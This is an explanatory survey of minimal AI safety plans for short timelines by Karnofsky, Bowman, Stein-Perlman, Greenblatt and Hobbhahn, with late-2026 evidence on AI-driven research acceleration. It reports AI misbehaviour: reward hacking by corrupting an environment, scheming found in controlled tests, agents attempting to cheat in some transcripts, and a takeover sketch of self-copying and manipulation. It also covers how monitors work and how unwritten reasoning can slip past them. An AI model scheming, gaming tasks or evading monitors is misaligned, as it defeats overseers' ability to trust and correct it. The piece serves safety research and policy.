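# Minimal AI safety plans for short timelines: what independent researchers propose and what AI companies do

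## Why researchers began writing plans for AI arriving within a few years

A minimal AI safety plan is a short list of measures that its author thinks an AI company must take even if it accepts little delay or cost. Researchers began publishing such plans in 2024, in case AI that can replace top human researchers arrives within a few years. Most of them work outside company leadership, either at safety nonprofits or as company employees writing in a personal capacity. Their plans are for the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

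The view that such AI is only a few years away is called short timelines. In a typical version, Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), AI would reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person eight hours in 2026 and replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. By 2028, companies would run between ten thousand and a million automated researchers. The dates matter because AI that does AI research can speed up work on its successors, which leaves people less time to find out whether they are safe. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of how AI might develop.

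### The risks the plans address

The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that looks good to a supervisor. *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives the example of a model whose code seems to work but also corrupts the development environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it did. If nobody notices, training rewards the model and strengthens a habit of looking for tricks that supervisors will miss.

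Scheming is when a misaligned AI deliberately hides its aims so that training and testing do not reveal them. Karnofsky describes how ordinary training could produce it. If developers penalise all the bad behaviour they see and trust the model once that behaviour stops, a model that has learned to wait to misbehave until nobody can stop it will pass as easily as an honest one. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for signs of scheming, and OpenAI's summary of *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with it in several leading models. The tests were controlled, so they do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

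Scheming could end in AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. In Karnofsky's sketch, a misaligned system with unrestricted internet access exploits security holes, copies itself until the copies rival the human population in number, and manipulates people into helping it.

AI control refers to safeguards meant to limit harm even if the AI is scheming. For example, a company might have a second AI system check each action an agent is about to take and block the dangerous ones. This can help even when the company doesn't know whether the agent is honest.

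Companies publish their commitments in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to measured model capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns of AI that greatly accelerates AI research by improving itself recursively, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI framework* (2025). Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the early warning level.

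### What "minimal" means

Hobbhahn imagines that a company convinced it will build human-level AI by 2027 asks him for a plan. It promises to carry out the plan but will not accept a delay of more than three months. A minimal plan is the best answer he can give that company. His advice takes the company's haste as given and leaves open whether it should build the system at all under those conditions. Hobbhahn doubts that his suggestions are anywhere near sufficient. He compares them to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone has mentioned airbags or seatbelts.

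A standard for acceptable risk, by contrast, sets a level of safety and requires the company to wait until it gets there, however long that takes. A standard and a minimal plan can both be lists of things a company should do, so readers can easily confuse them. But a company could finish every item on a minimal plan and still be taking a risk that the plan's author thinks nobody should take.

### Karnofsky's essay and his playbook

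The genre goes back to August 2022, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what a company could do if it had to align transformative AI almost at once. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and the pace of research on the scale of an industrial revolution. Karnofsky called the exercise a nearcast, meaning that he assumed the key events would happen very soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. His fictional company, Magma, can build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy it. Magma could use that time, its lead over its nearest rival, for safety work.

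Magma may release a misaligned AI if it deploys its system, but if it holds back, a less careful company may release one later. Karnofsky proposes building relatively safe AI and using it to work on the problem. This AI would do alignment research for the next generation of systems, patch the security holes that misaligned systems would exploit, and help companies and governments monitor one another.

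To make AI safe enough for that, Magma would reward its models more accurately, train them on unfamiliar situations, and have AI systems examine one another's reasoning. It would also keep testing whether any of this worked. If the tests pointed to serious misalignment, Magma would use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. Karnofsky concluded that the risk was serious but not inevitable.

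Karnofsky's essay already outlines much of what later plans propose, but it doesn't set priorities. He saw no path that would clearly secure honesty in a model, willingness to accept shutdown, or any of the other properties he wanted, so he advised trying for all of them as far as time and resources allowed. A company with nearly two years might manage that, but one with three months has to choose which properties to pursue.

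In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Karnofsky proposed a "playbook" of measures instead of a plan. Each measure would help a little if it succeeded a little, and would help even if people neglected the others. He argued that people need a plan when they are almost sure to fail by default and must hit several goals to succeed, as when starting a company. He did not think AI risk was like that. He saw a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries, though he did not consider that chance good enough.

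He sorted the measures into four kinds:

- Alignment research. Modest progress might be enough if the first human-level systems turn out to be fairly easy to align.
- Standards and monitoring. Even a vague, voluntary standard that companies could game would push them to invest in safety, and governments might later copy it into law.
- A successful but careful AI company. With a lead of several months it could run huge amounts of automated alignment research.
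- Information security. Imperfect protection would still be worth a lot if it meant that stealing a model took months.

Karnofsky called helping AI companies the trickiest item and the one with the most potential for harm. He disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and that she owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He concluded that work on the four kinds of measure was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for now.

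### Why a playbook no longer seemed enough

Hobbhahn disagreed. He called Karnofsky's 2022 list and a checklist by Sam Bowman of Anthropic insufficient for the stakes, but acknowledged that neither author had meant to write an extensive plan.

Hobbhahn and Karnofsky seem to disagree mainly about what happens by default. Hobbhahn thinks companies will face catastrophe unless they at least keep their models secure against theft and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming. By Karnofsky's own definition, that situation calls for a plan. Under the playbook, good alignment research can make up for poor security. Hobbhahn thinks it mostly cannot, because nobody can guarantee that whoever steals a model will use the safety measures its developer worked out. Both have only informed judgement to go on, and a reader who shares Karnofsky's view of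 the default odds has less reason to want a plan.

Magma was a thought experiment in 2022, but by January 2025 Hobbhahn thought a real company might be in Magma's position within two years, and with less time to spare. He pointed out that progress had been faster than most people expected, that the companies themselves expected this timeline, and that people who had left the companies, and so had less reason to exaggerate, often agreed. He also saw no fundamental obstacle left after OpenAI's o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering. He thought a chance of more than about 10% that this timeline was right was enough to require a plan, and he called on companies to publish theirs in detail.

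### Who wrote the plans

Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, but he wrote in a personal capacity. Redwood Research, a nonprofit led by Buck Shlegeris, developed the idea of AI control, and its researchers wrote several of the plans. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices. Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also wrote his checklist in a personal capacity.

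The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is more distant from the companies. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In November 2026 the group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which goes well beyond a minimal plan.

These writers belong to a small circle. Hobbhahn thanks Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Joshua Clymer, who all wrote later plans, for comments on his draft. Karnofsky based his essay heavily on conversations with a few colleagues, one of whom, Ajeya Cotra, now works at METR. Agreement among the plans is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never met.

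### The evidence from late 2026

By the end of 2026, the period the plans describe had begun. Staff at METR, which has worked with most of the large American AI companies on assessing risk, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

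The estimate is uncertain, with METR's range running from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check that evidence.

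Still, Anthropic had recently thought a doubling was far off. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, quotes the company's estimate that AI's boost to productivity would have to be roughly ten times larger than it was then before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research was sceptical, and guessed that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

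OpenAI's figures come from its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, working without human help, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hobbhahn had expected AI to do eight-hour engineering tasks reliably in 2026. A 35% success rate falls short of that, although OpenAI's research tasks may well be harder than those he had in mind. The company still describes people as central to the work, Udinmwen notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

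Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. None of the work counted as fully autonomous. Because Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own contribution, the exact percentage deserves some caution. Lenient grading is less likely to explain the rise over six months, unless the grader was much more lenient about August than about February.

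Results from other tests are less dramatic. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to its report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

METR's estimate nevertheless led forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50%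 chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the redacted METR report influenced the forecast most, and the group inferred from it an acceleration so large that their own model had given it less than a 4% chance. They have not settled on why the model was wrong. As recently as February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Since the forecast has changed this much within a year, it could change back. However, OpenAI's own target is not much later. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company reports strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

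## Two task lists for AI companies from autumn 2024

In autumn 2024, Sam Bowman and Zach Stein-Perlman each published a list of what an AI company should do before AI can take over its research. Bowman mostly listed goals, such as knowing how to align an AI much smarter than its developers. Stein-Perlman mostly listed actions, such as rebuilding data centres so that even a powerful state would struggle to steal a model. Neither man set a limit on delay, whereas Hobbhahn, writing a few months later, set one of three months.

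### Bowman's three chapters

In *The Checklist* (2024), Bowman set out what he thought Anthropic, his employer, or a similarly placed company would have to achieve for superhuman AI to go well. He drew on discussions inside the company but warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* nevertheless lists the piece as part of Anthropic's public alignment agenda.

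Bowman thinks transformative AI will probably arrive this decade if it is possible at all. He defines it more narrowly than Karnofsky did, as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. Much stronger systems might follow within months or a few years. He divides the company's work into three chapters according to how capable its best models are. Each chapter roughly matches an AI Safety Level (ASL), a step on Anthropic's scale for how much protection a model needs.

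Chapter 1, on preparation, contains 19 goals. Bowman calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority, subject to strict safety constraints, because he thinks Anthropic cannot do much useful safety work without access to the best models. The company must also learn to align the first transformative systems well, though not perfectly. He accepts some risk because people will not yet trust these systems with the most important decisions and will probably catch bad behaviour before it becomes a catastrophe. But he wants methods that would make the systems safe enough to sell widely, not just to use inside the company with experts watching.

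Because alignment may fail, Bowman also wants safeguards that prevent serious harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. He thinks these safeguards may matter as much as alignment during Chapter 1, partly because progress on them is easier to measure. Researchers can deliberately build misaligned models and test whether those models get past the safeguards.

Many of the other goals concern proving to outsiders that all this works. Bowman wants Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pass what he calls the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI risk. To pass, the policy must make a rival company that adopts it behave safely, or at least fail visibly, even if the person in charge thinks the safety worries are mostly nonsense. For more capable models, Anthropic would have to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that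 a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's board would approve them, but Bowman also wants widely trusted outside organisations to judge them. He calls the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic cannot fix directly, since an organisation that Anthropic set up would have a conflict of interest.

Chapter 2, which Bowman calls "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", is the period when the best models can do the work of human researchers. By the end of it, the company must have fully solved alignment for much smarter systems, or solved something almost as hard, such as making sure that an AI always accepts correction. Bowman expects automated researchers to do much of this work while people still understand enough to judge how it is going. He doesn't expect the company to trust its models with free access to its code, so engineers' time will still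 limit how fast the company can move. The company must also test its models after every significant advance and protect them against the most capable states, perhaps by disconnecting the models from outside networks.

Bowman sets no goals for Chapter 3, when AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks a company that has not solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error, and that any remaining research would be better left to the AI systems. If the company still has major decisions to make, he thinks it should help hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

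Anthropic has since tried some of the homework, reporting in August 2026 that Claude agents had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure in small models. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and revised it. On deception, they closed on average 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%, although the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of its gap in 60 hours. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

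These results support Bowman's expectation for problems that researchers can already measure. They are much weaker evidence that AI can finish Chapter 2, because nobody has a benchmark that shows whether a superhuman system is aligned. The agents also needed monitoring, which found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic warns that future models may leave fewer traces of cheating in their written reasoning.

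### Greenblatt's different end goal

In a long reply to Bowman, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked what situation Anthropic was trying to reach. He understood the plan to be that Anthropic would solve alignment perfectly and then hand things over to the government. He doubted that any known line of research was likely to produce a perfect solution, and he worried that a government in that position would build far smarter AI as quickly as it could.

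Greenblatt would aim for AI systems that can replace top human experts without being much smarter than them. People would need to trust these systems at least as much as they trust well-regarded humans, even on hard questions whose answers nobody can check. The systems would then have more than three years before anyone had to build much stronger AI to stay competitive. They would use that time to work out what to do next, which might mean aligning superintelligence, seeking a longer delay or trying a completely different kind of AI.

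He imagines getting there in stages. The company would first use AI control to get work out of systems that might be scheming, and would keep those safeguards as the systems became as capable as top experts. It would relax the safeguards only after ruling out serious misalignment, and would start deferring to the systems only after that.

This end goal makes alignment easier in one way, because people can still roughly follow what a human-level system is doing. Greenblatt guessed that even with only token effort the risk from such systems would be around 25%, and he expected much smarter ones to be more likely to scheme. But the goal also requires the system to have good judgement. A system that isn't scheming may still lack it, and then people could not safely defer to it on questions without clear answers.

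It also means the company has to create the extra years. Bowman's list includes demonstrations that make emerging risks obvious to policymakers. Greenblatt would go much further and use huge amounts of AI labour to gain time. AI systems could improve satellite tracking of data centres, find better ways to verify agreements, and develop incentives for other countries to hold back.

The extra years help little if someone steals the model and uses it to race ahead, so security has to come sooner. RAND, a research institute, rates a company's security from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker the company can stop. Greenblatt read Bowman as asking for about SL4 when transformative AI first appears. SL4 would stop routine state attacks but not a state's top-priority operations. Greenblatt wanted SL5 by the time AI makes AI researchers more than five times as productive, and thought a company would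 need even stronger security within about a year. He thought security was the most important thing to work on if timelines are short.

SL5 may be out of reach for a company acting alone. Anthropic (2026), explaining a revision of its safety framework, cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can replace a company's researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt wanted security one level higher at about the same stage.

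Greenblatt's proposal also has a large gap. When another commenter asked how he would align human-level systems well enough to defer to them, he admitted that he had no amazing proposals and that the main plan was to do a lot of research with the AI systems themselves. A different commenter doubted that the US government would be able or willing to enforce a worldwide halt. Without one, a company could give its AI systems only as much time as its own lead allowed.

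### Stein-Perlman's actions

In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman (2024) adopted Greenblatt's end goal, which he called the best plan he had heard. He rejected solving safety perfectly and then handing over to a democratic process, because he thought that solving it would probably take years after superintelligence became possible and that by default somebody would build superintelligence in the meantime. He assumed that after the first AI able to replace top scientists, a company would need five to ten years to build systems it could safely defer to.

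Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch scorecard, addressed his list to responsible companies acting alone. He would ask less responsible ones mainly to be more transparent and to become responsible. His actions fall into three groups:

- Safeguards on the models. The company should prepare for very strong security, be ready to control models that might scheme, and keep users away from dangerous capabilities.
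- Openness. Outside auditors should review the company's risk assessments and publish their conclusions by the time AI can triple the pace of research. The company should also share safety research, keep policymakers informed, let staff discuss their views, and say how likely it thinks the worst outcomes are.
- Planning. The company should know what it will do once AI can replace top scientists, and should decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which safeguards.

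He included an action if he thought a responsible company should take it even if its rivals didn't, because the added safety was worth the loss in competitiveness. He was unsure whether two of his items met this standard: preventing misuse, because he thought misuse could have some good indirect effects, and outside review of risk assessments, because it might achieve little if only one company did it.

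He put figures on only one item, security strong enough to stop the most capable states. Running a company under such security is very expensive, and he thought it was not yet necessary in 2024, so he asked companies to be able to switch it on within about three months. *What AI companies should do* gives $10 billion up front, $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research as an example of reasonable upper limits on the expense and disruption. He wanted companies to be ready before 2027 and to start with the physical work on data centres, because AI could later speed up most of the rest.

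### Setting safeguards in advance

Stein-Perlman says a company should decide beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability or a certain warning sign turns up, rather than act on guesses about which risks will appear. For example, a company could promise to have control measures in place by the time its models can plausibly scheme, and to pause deployment or go on high alert if it catches one scheming.

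People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a rule. Those who are worried expect warning signs to appear and trigger the safeguards, while those who aren't worried expect no warning signs and so think the promise will be almost no burden. The rule is less useful to someone who fears that a scheming AI will give no warning.

Anthropic had built its safety framework on this principle in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the ASL-3 protections it switched on in May 2025 proved affordable.

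The rule works less well when a safeguard takes a long time to build, as Stein-Perlman recognised in the case of security. A company that waited for the warning sign might find that its data centres needed years of work, and would then have to continue unsafely or pause while less careful rivals pulled ahead. He wanted companies to start work on security at once, whatever they had promised. But people who doubt the risk would then have to spend money before seeing any evidence for it, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

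Companies also have to recognise warning signs, and people who agree on a rule can still disagree about whether a model has triggered it. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

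Anthropic's recommendations to the industry no longer rely on AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now asks each developer to make a strong argument that its systems are safe, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

### Costs, priorities and missed goals

A company would have trouble estimating the burden of following either list. Bowman gives no figures. He says, for instance, that ASL-4 security is about the most Anthropic could manage without seriously disrupting its work. One commenter pointed out that he never weighs the benefits of staying at the frontier against the danger of pushing it forward. This omission is serious because he calls staying at the frontier perhaps the top priority. Without that comparison, a reader who thinks Anthropic is speeding up the race has no reason to accept the rest of the list.

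Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a good version of his post would set out each action's drawbacks and say which were worth accepting. Commenters disagreed even about actions that seem to have few drawbacks. One reader thought most forms of transparency would take little time or effort. Greenblatt replied that strong whistleblower protections could lead to leaks of company secrets, and that a better-informed government might merge the companies into a national programme to build AI faster.

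Bowman orders the work chronologically, but he doesn't say which of the 19 goals in Chapter 1 a company with only a year left should drop. The closest he comes to a method for choosing is to judge safety research by how likely it is to fill a gap in one of a few draft safety cases. Stein-Perlman is more selective, moving less important or more speculative actions into a footnote and setting deadlines for some of the others.

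The two lists treat research secrets differently. Bowman wants Anthropic to protect its key research findings, even though departing staff can take that knowledge with them. Stein-Perlman would concentrate on protecting the models and code, since strict secrecy would make it harder for staff to talk to outsiders and might impair their thinking. A commenter asked what would happen if a researcher found a way to make training a million times more efficient. A leak of that discovery could be more dangerous than a leak of the company's best model, and Stein-Perlman's list includes no plan for it.

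If Anthropic could not make its systems safe, Bowman expected it to pause until it could, with no guarantee of how long that would take. He wanted it to prepare so that a pause would not destroy its finances and morale. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because it saw little point in restricting itself while competitors continued development. Stein-Perlman says what to do if a company catches a model scheming, but his plan for the years after that depends on the US government stopping everyone else from building superintelligence. He notes that a company needs a playbook for when its assumptions fail, but he does not provide one.

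Bowman gives a fuller answer for alignment in Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*. The company would audit a model several times during training, using many different methods. If it found signs of misalignment, it would look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, it would change its plans and explain as well as it could why alignment seemed so hard. Bowman largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety, at least for systems of about human level, and hopes automated researchers will find something better for the stronger systems that follow.

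Retrying is risky because each attempt favours models that pass the audits, including misaligned models that have become good at evading them. Bowman thinks a company with excellent versions of all the checks he lists might be able to retry thousands of times without making the checks much less reliable. If it has only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of retries could be too many.

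## Hobbhahn's two-layer plan for a company that will delay at most three months

Hobbhahn planned for a more difficult company than Bowman or Stein-Perlman did. The company in *What's the short timeline plan?* is sure it will have AI as good as its top researchers by 2027, and it will accept at most three months' delay. Layer 1 of his plan contains the measures he considers absolutely required, and Layer 2 contains important ones that a company short of time should put second. He says a great plan would have three more layers that he doesn't mention. He meant the post to be low-effort, with almost no theory behind it, and hoped others would write something better.

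### His timeline and what happened

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected of AI |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Does 30-minute machine-learning engineering tasks fairly reliably, and tasks of two to four hours if engineers work hard to get the best out of it |
| 2025 | Does tasks of two to four hours reliably, and sometimes research good enough for a conference workshop |
| 2026 | Does eight-hour tasks reliably, and sometimes novel research good enough for a top conference |
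| 2027 | Can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss in performance |
| 2028 | Works as 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers, and can do roughly every knowledge-based job |
| 2029 | Can do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024, helped by much better robots |
| 2030 | Runs as billions of superhuman systems throughout society, including politics and the military |

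These were his median dates. He thought AI might replace a top researcher as early as the end of 2025, which did not happen. He also took seriously the argument that a hardware shortage would slow self-improving AI, but found it plausible that better software alone would be enough.

METR's "time horizon" is the closest thing to a test of the early dates. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take them before a model's chance of success falls to a given level. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours at 50%, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Hobbhahn's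 milestone for 2025 was therefore met if "reliably" means 50% of the time, but GPT-5 fell far short if it means 80%.

Some people had thought AI might progress even faster in 2025. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that by August, models would be able to complete tasks that take people eight hours, with a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was instead about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

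In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although METR had so few long tasks left that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

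Inside OpenAI, agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours in October 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's full day of work. Its human testers come to each task with little background, as a new hire would, and a computer can score the results, which is rarely true of ordinary work.

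Hobbhahn also expected some high-quality novel research in 2026, and results so far have depended on whether the answer can be checked. Hobbhahn noted in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that a computer had verified the proof. That result is far beyond a conference paper. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff did not find any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Top researchers have to do that kind of work too. Even so, Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027, the year Hobbhahn gave.

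### Two things the company must not get wrong

Hobbhahn thinks the default outcome is catastrophic unless the company achieves two things. The first is security of at least SL4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher. This security should stop outsiders from stealing the model, the model from copying itself out of the company, and insiders from secretly retraining it. It should also protect research secrets that would let a rival catch up without stealing the model. If security fails, most other safety work loses its value.

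The other is that the first AI to speed up research a great deal, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming. A company could meet this requirement even with a scheming model if it caught the model or blocked its plans. Hobbhahn wants the company to use this AI for safety research on its successors. If the AI could sabotage that research undetected, the company would have no sound basis for trusting any later system.

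Hobbhahn's own organisation, Apollo Research, has since asked for more. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never tried while working inside the company, and that monitors would notice if it reasoned about trying. A company that had caught and contained a scheming model could satisfy Hobbhahn's 2025 plan, but it could not claim that the model had never tried.

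If both requirements hold, Hobbhahn imagines one or a few projects, almost certainly in the United States, protected by the government and the military. They keep their most advanced models from the public and use them largely for safety work, doing a hundred years' worth of human research in less than one year. The results then make the next system safe enough to continue. He calls this a minimal stable solution. It also requires leaders who would use the AI for safety work, and no war or sabotage in the meantime.

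Commenters doubted that the plan would be stable. One pointed out that it depends on the United States keeping its lead, and that SL4 is too weak to protect that lead from a top state attacker. Hobbhahn had settled for SL4 because he thought nobody could implement all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years. The commenter agreed that a company couldn't do it alone, but saw this as a reason to ask for heavy government investment. Another complained that RAND's report leaves out the possibility that an AI becomes the attacker during its own training. If that criticism is right, a company could reach SL4 and still be unprepared for a model that tries to copy itself out, which is one of the threats Hobbhahn names.

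A third commenter asked about rivals that catch up without stealing anything. Nine weeks after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a roughly comparable model, probably without theft. If the true lead is nine weeks, a company that delayed for the full three months would fall behind before the delay ended. Its safety research would not stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous system. Hobbhahn's plan does not address this problem, because he assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing and aims only to make the leader's first such system safe.

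### What he assumes will not improve

With only two or three years to work in, Hobbhahn thinks a plan should not count on good luck. He makes four assumptions:

- No field of safety research has a breakthrough big enough to give confidence on its own.
- Companies have somewhat better versions of the tools they already use, such as monitoring and basic alignment training.
- Governments might turn some voluntary commitments into law or require outside audits, but they pass no major legislation and sign no major treaty.
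- The first AI that can replace researchers is a language model much like those of early 2025, with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and better memory. People may no longer be able to follow its reasoning.

Hobbhahn is more hopeful about the period after the company has human-level systems that are aligned enough to work with, around 2028 on his timeline. He thinks alignment research could advance a lot then. The plan only has to get the company to that point without irreversible harm.

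### Layer 1

Hobbhahn's first measure is to keep the model's reasoning readable, meaning that people can directly understand what the model writes as it works and that the writing reflects the actual reasons for its actions. He thought the field had been very lucky that so much of the reasoning of early 2025 models was visible. To keep it visible, he would accept twice the running cost in normal uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones. He would also give low priority to designs that do away with written reasoning, such as Meta's COCONUT, in which a model reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. One commenter predicted that such designs would perform much better in the long run. If that is right, companies that keep reasoning readable will give up more performance over time.

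When another commenter asked how anyone could know that a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasons, Hobbhahn replied that common sense was not good enough. He suggested testing models with and without written reasoning, or changing the logic in that reasoning to see whether the model's answer changes. He wanted companies to build hundreds of such tests and to find out whether training a model to reason more readably removes unwanted reasoning or only hides it.

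Readable reasoning offers less protection if a model can do hard work without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does tasks without written reasoning. The model probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although the tests were nearly too easy to give a confident figure. The same researchers had expected, based on data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. A model that can do a person's half hour of work without writing it down could do some planning that no reader of its written reasoning would see.

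While models' reasoning stays readable, Hobbhahn's main defence is very detailed monitoring. Small, fast models would read everything a larger model writes and does, looking for signs that it is hiding a goal, trying to weaken oversight or gathering resources. Probes, simple calculations on the larger model's internal activity, would check for the same signs, and they need so little compute that a company could run thousands at once. The monitors would also compare conversations to see whether the model pursues the same goal across many of them. A commenter suggested a way to do some of this with almost no extra compute. Companies can already use a small model to draft text for a large one to check, and the small model could flag suspicious passages as it drafts.

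Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make monitoring work. Someone has to collect useful examples of bad behaviour and set thresholds that catch it without constant false alarms. He wanted every company to have a full team for this, starting with the agents that work inside the company, where the stakes are higher than in most chatbot conversations. His organisation now has a commercial interest in monitoring. In January 2026, a year after he published the plan, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation with a product team for monitoring AI agents.

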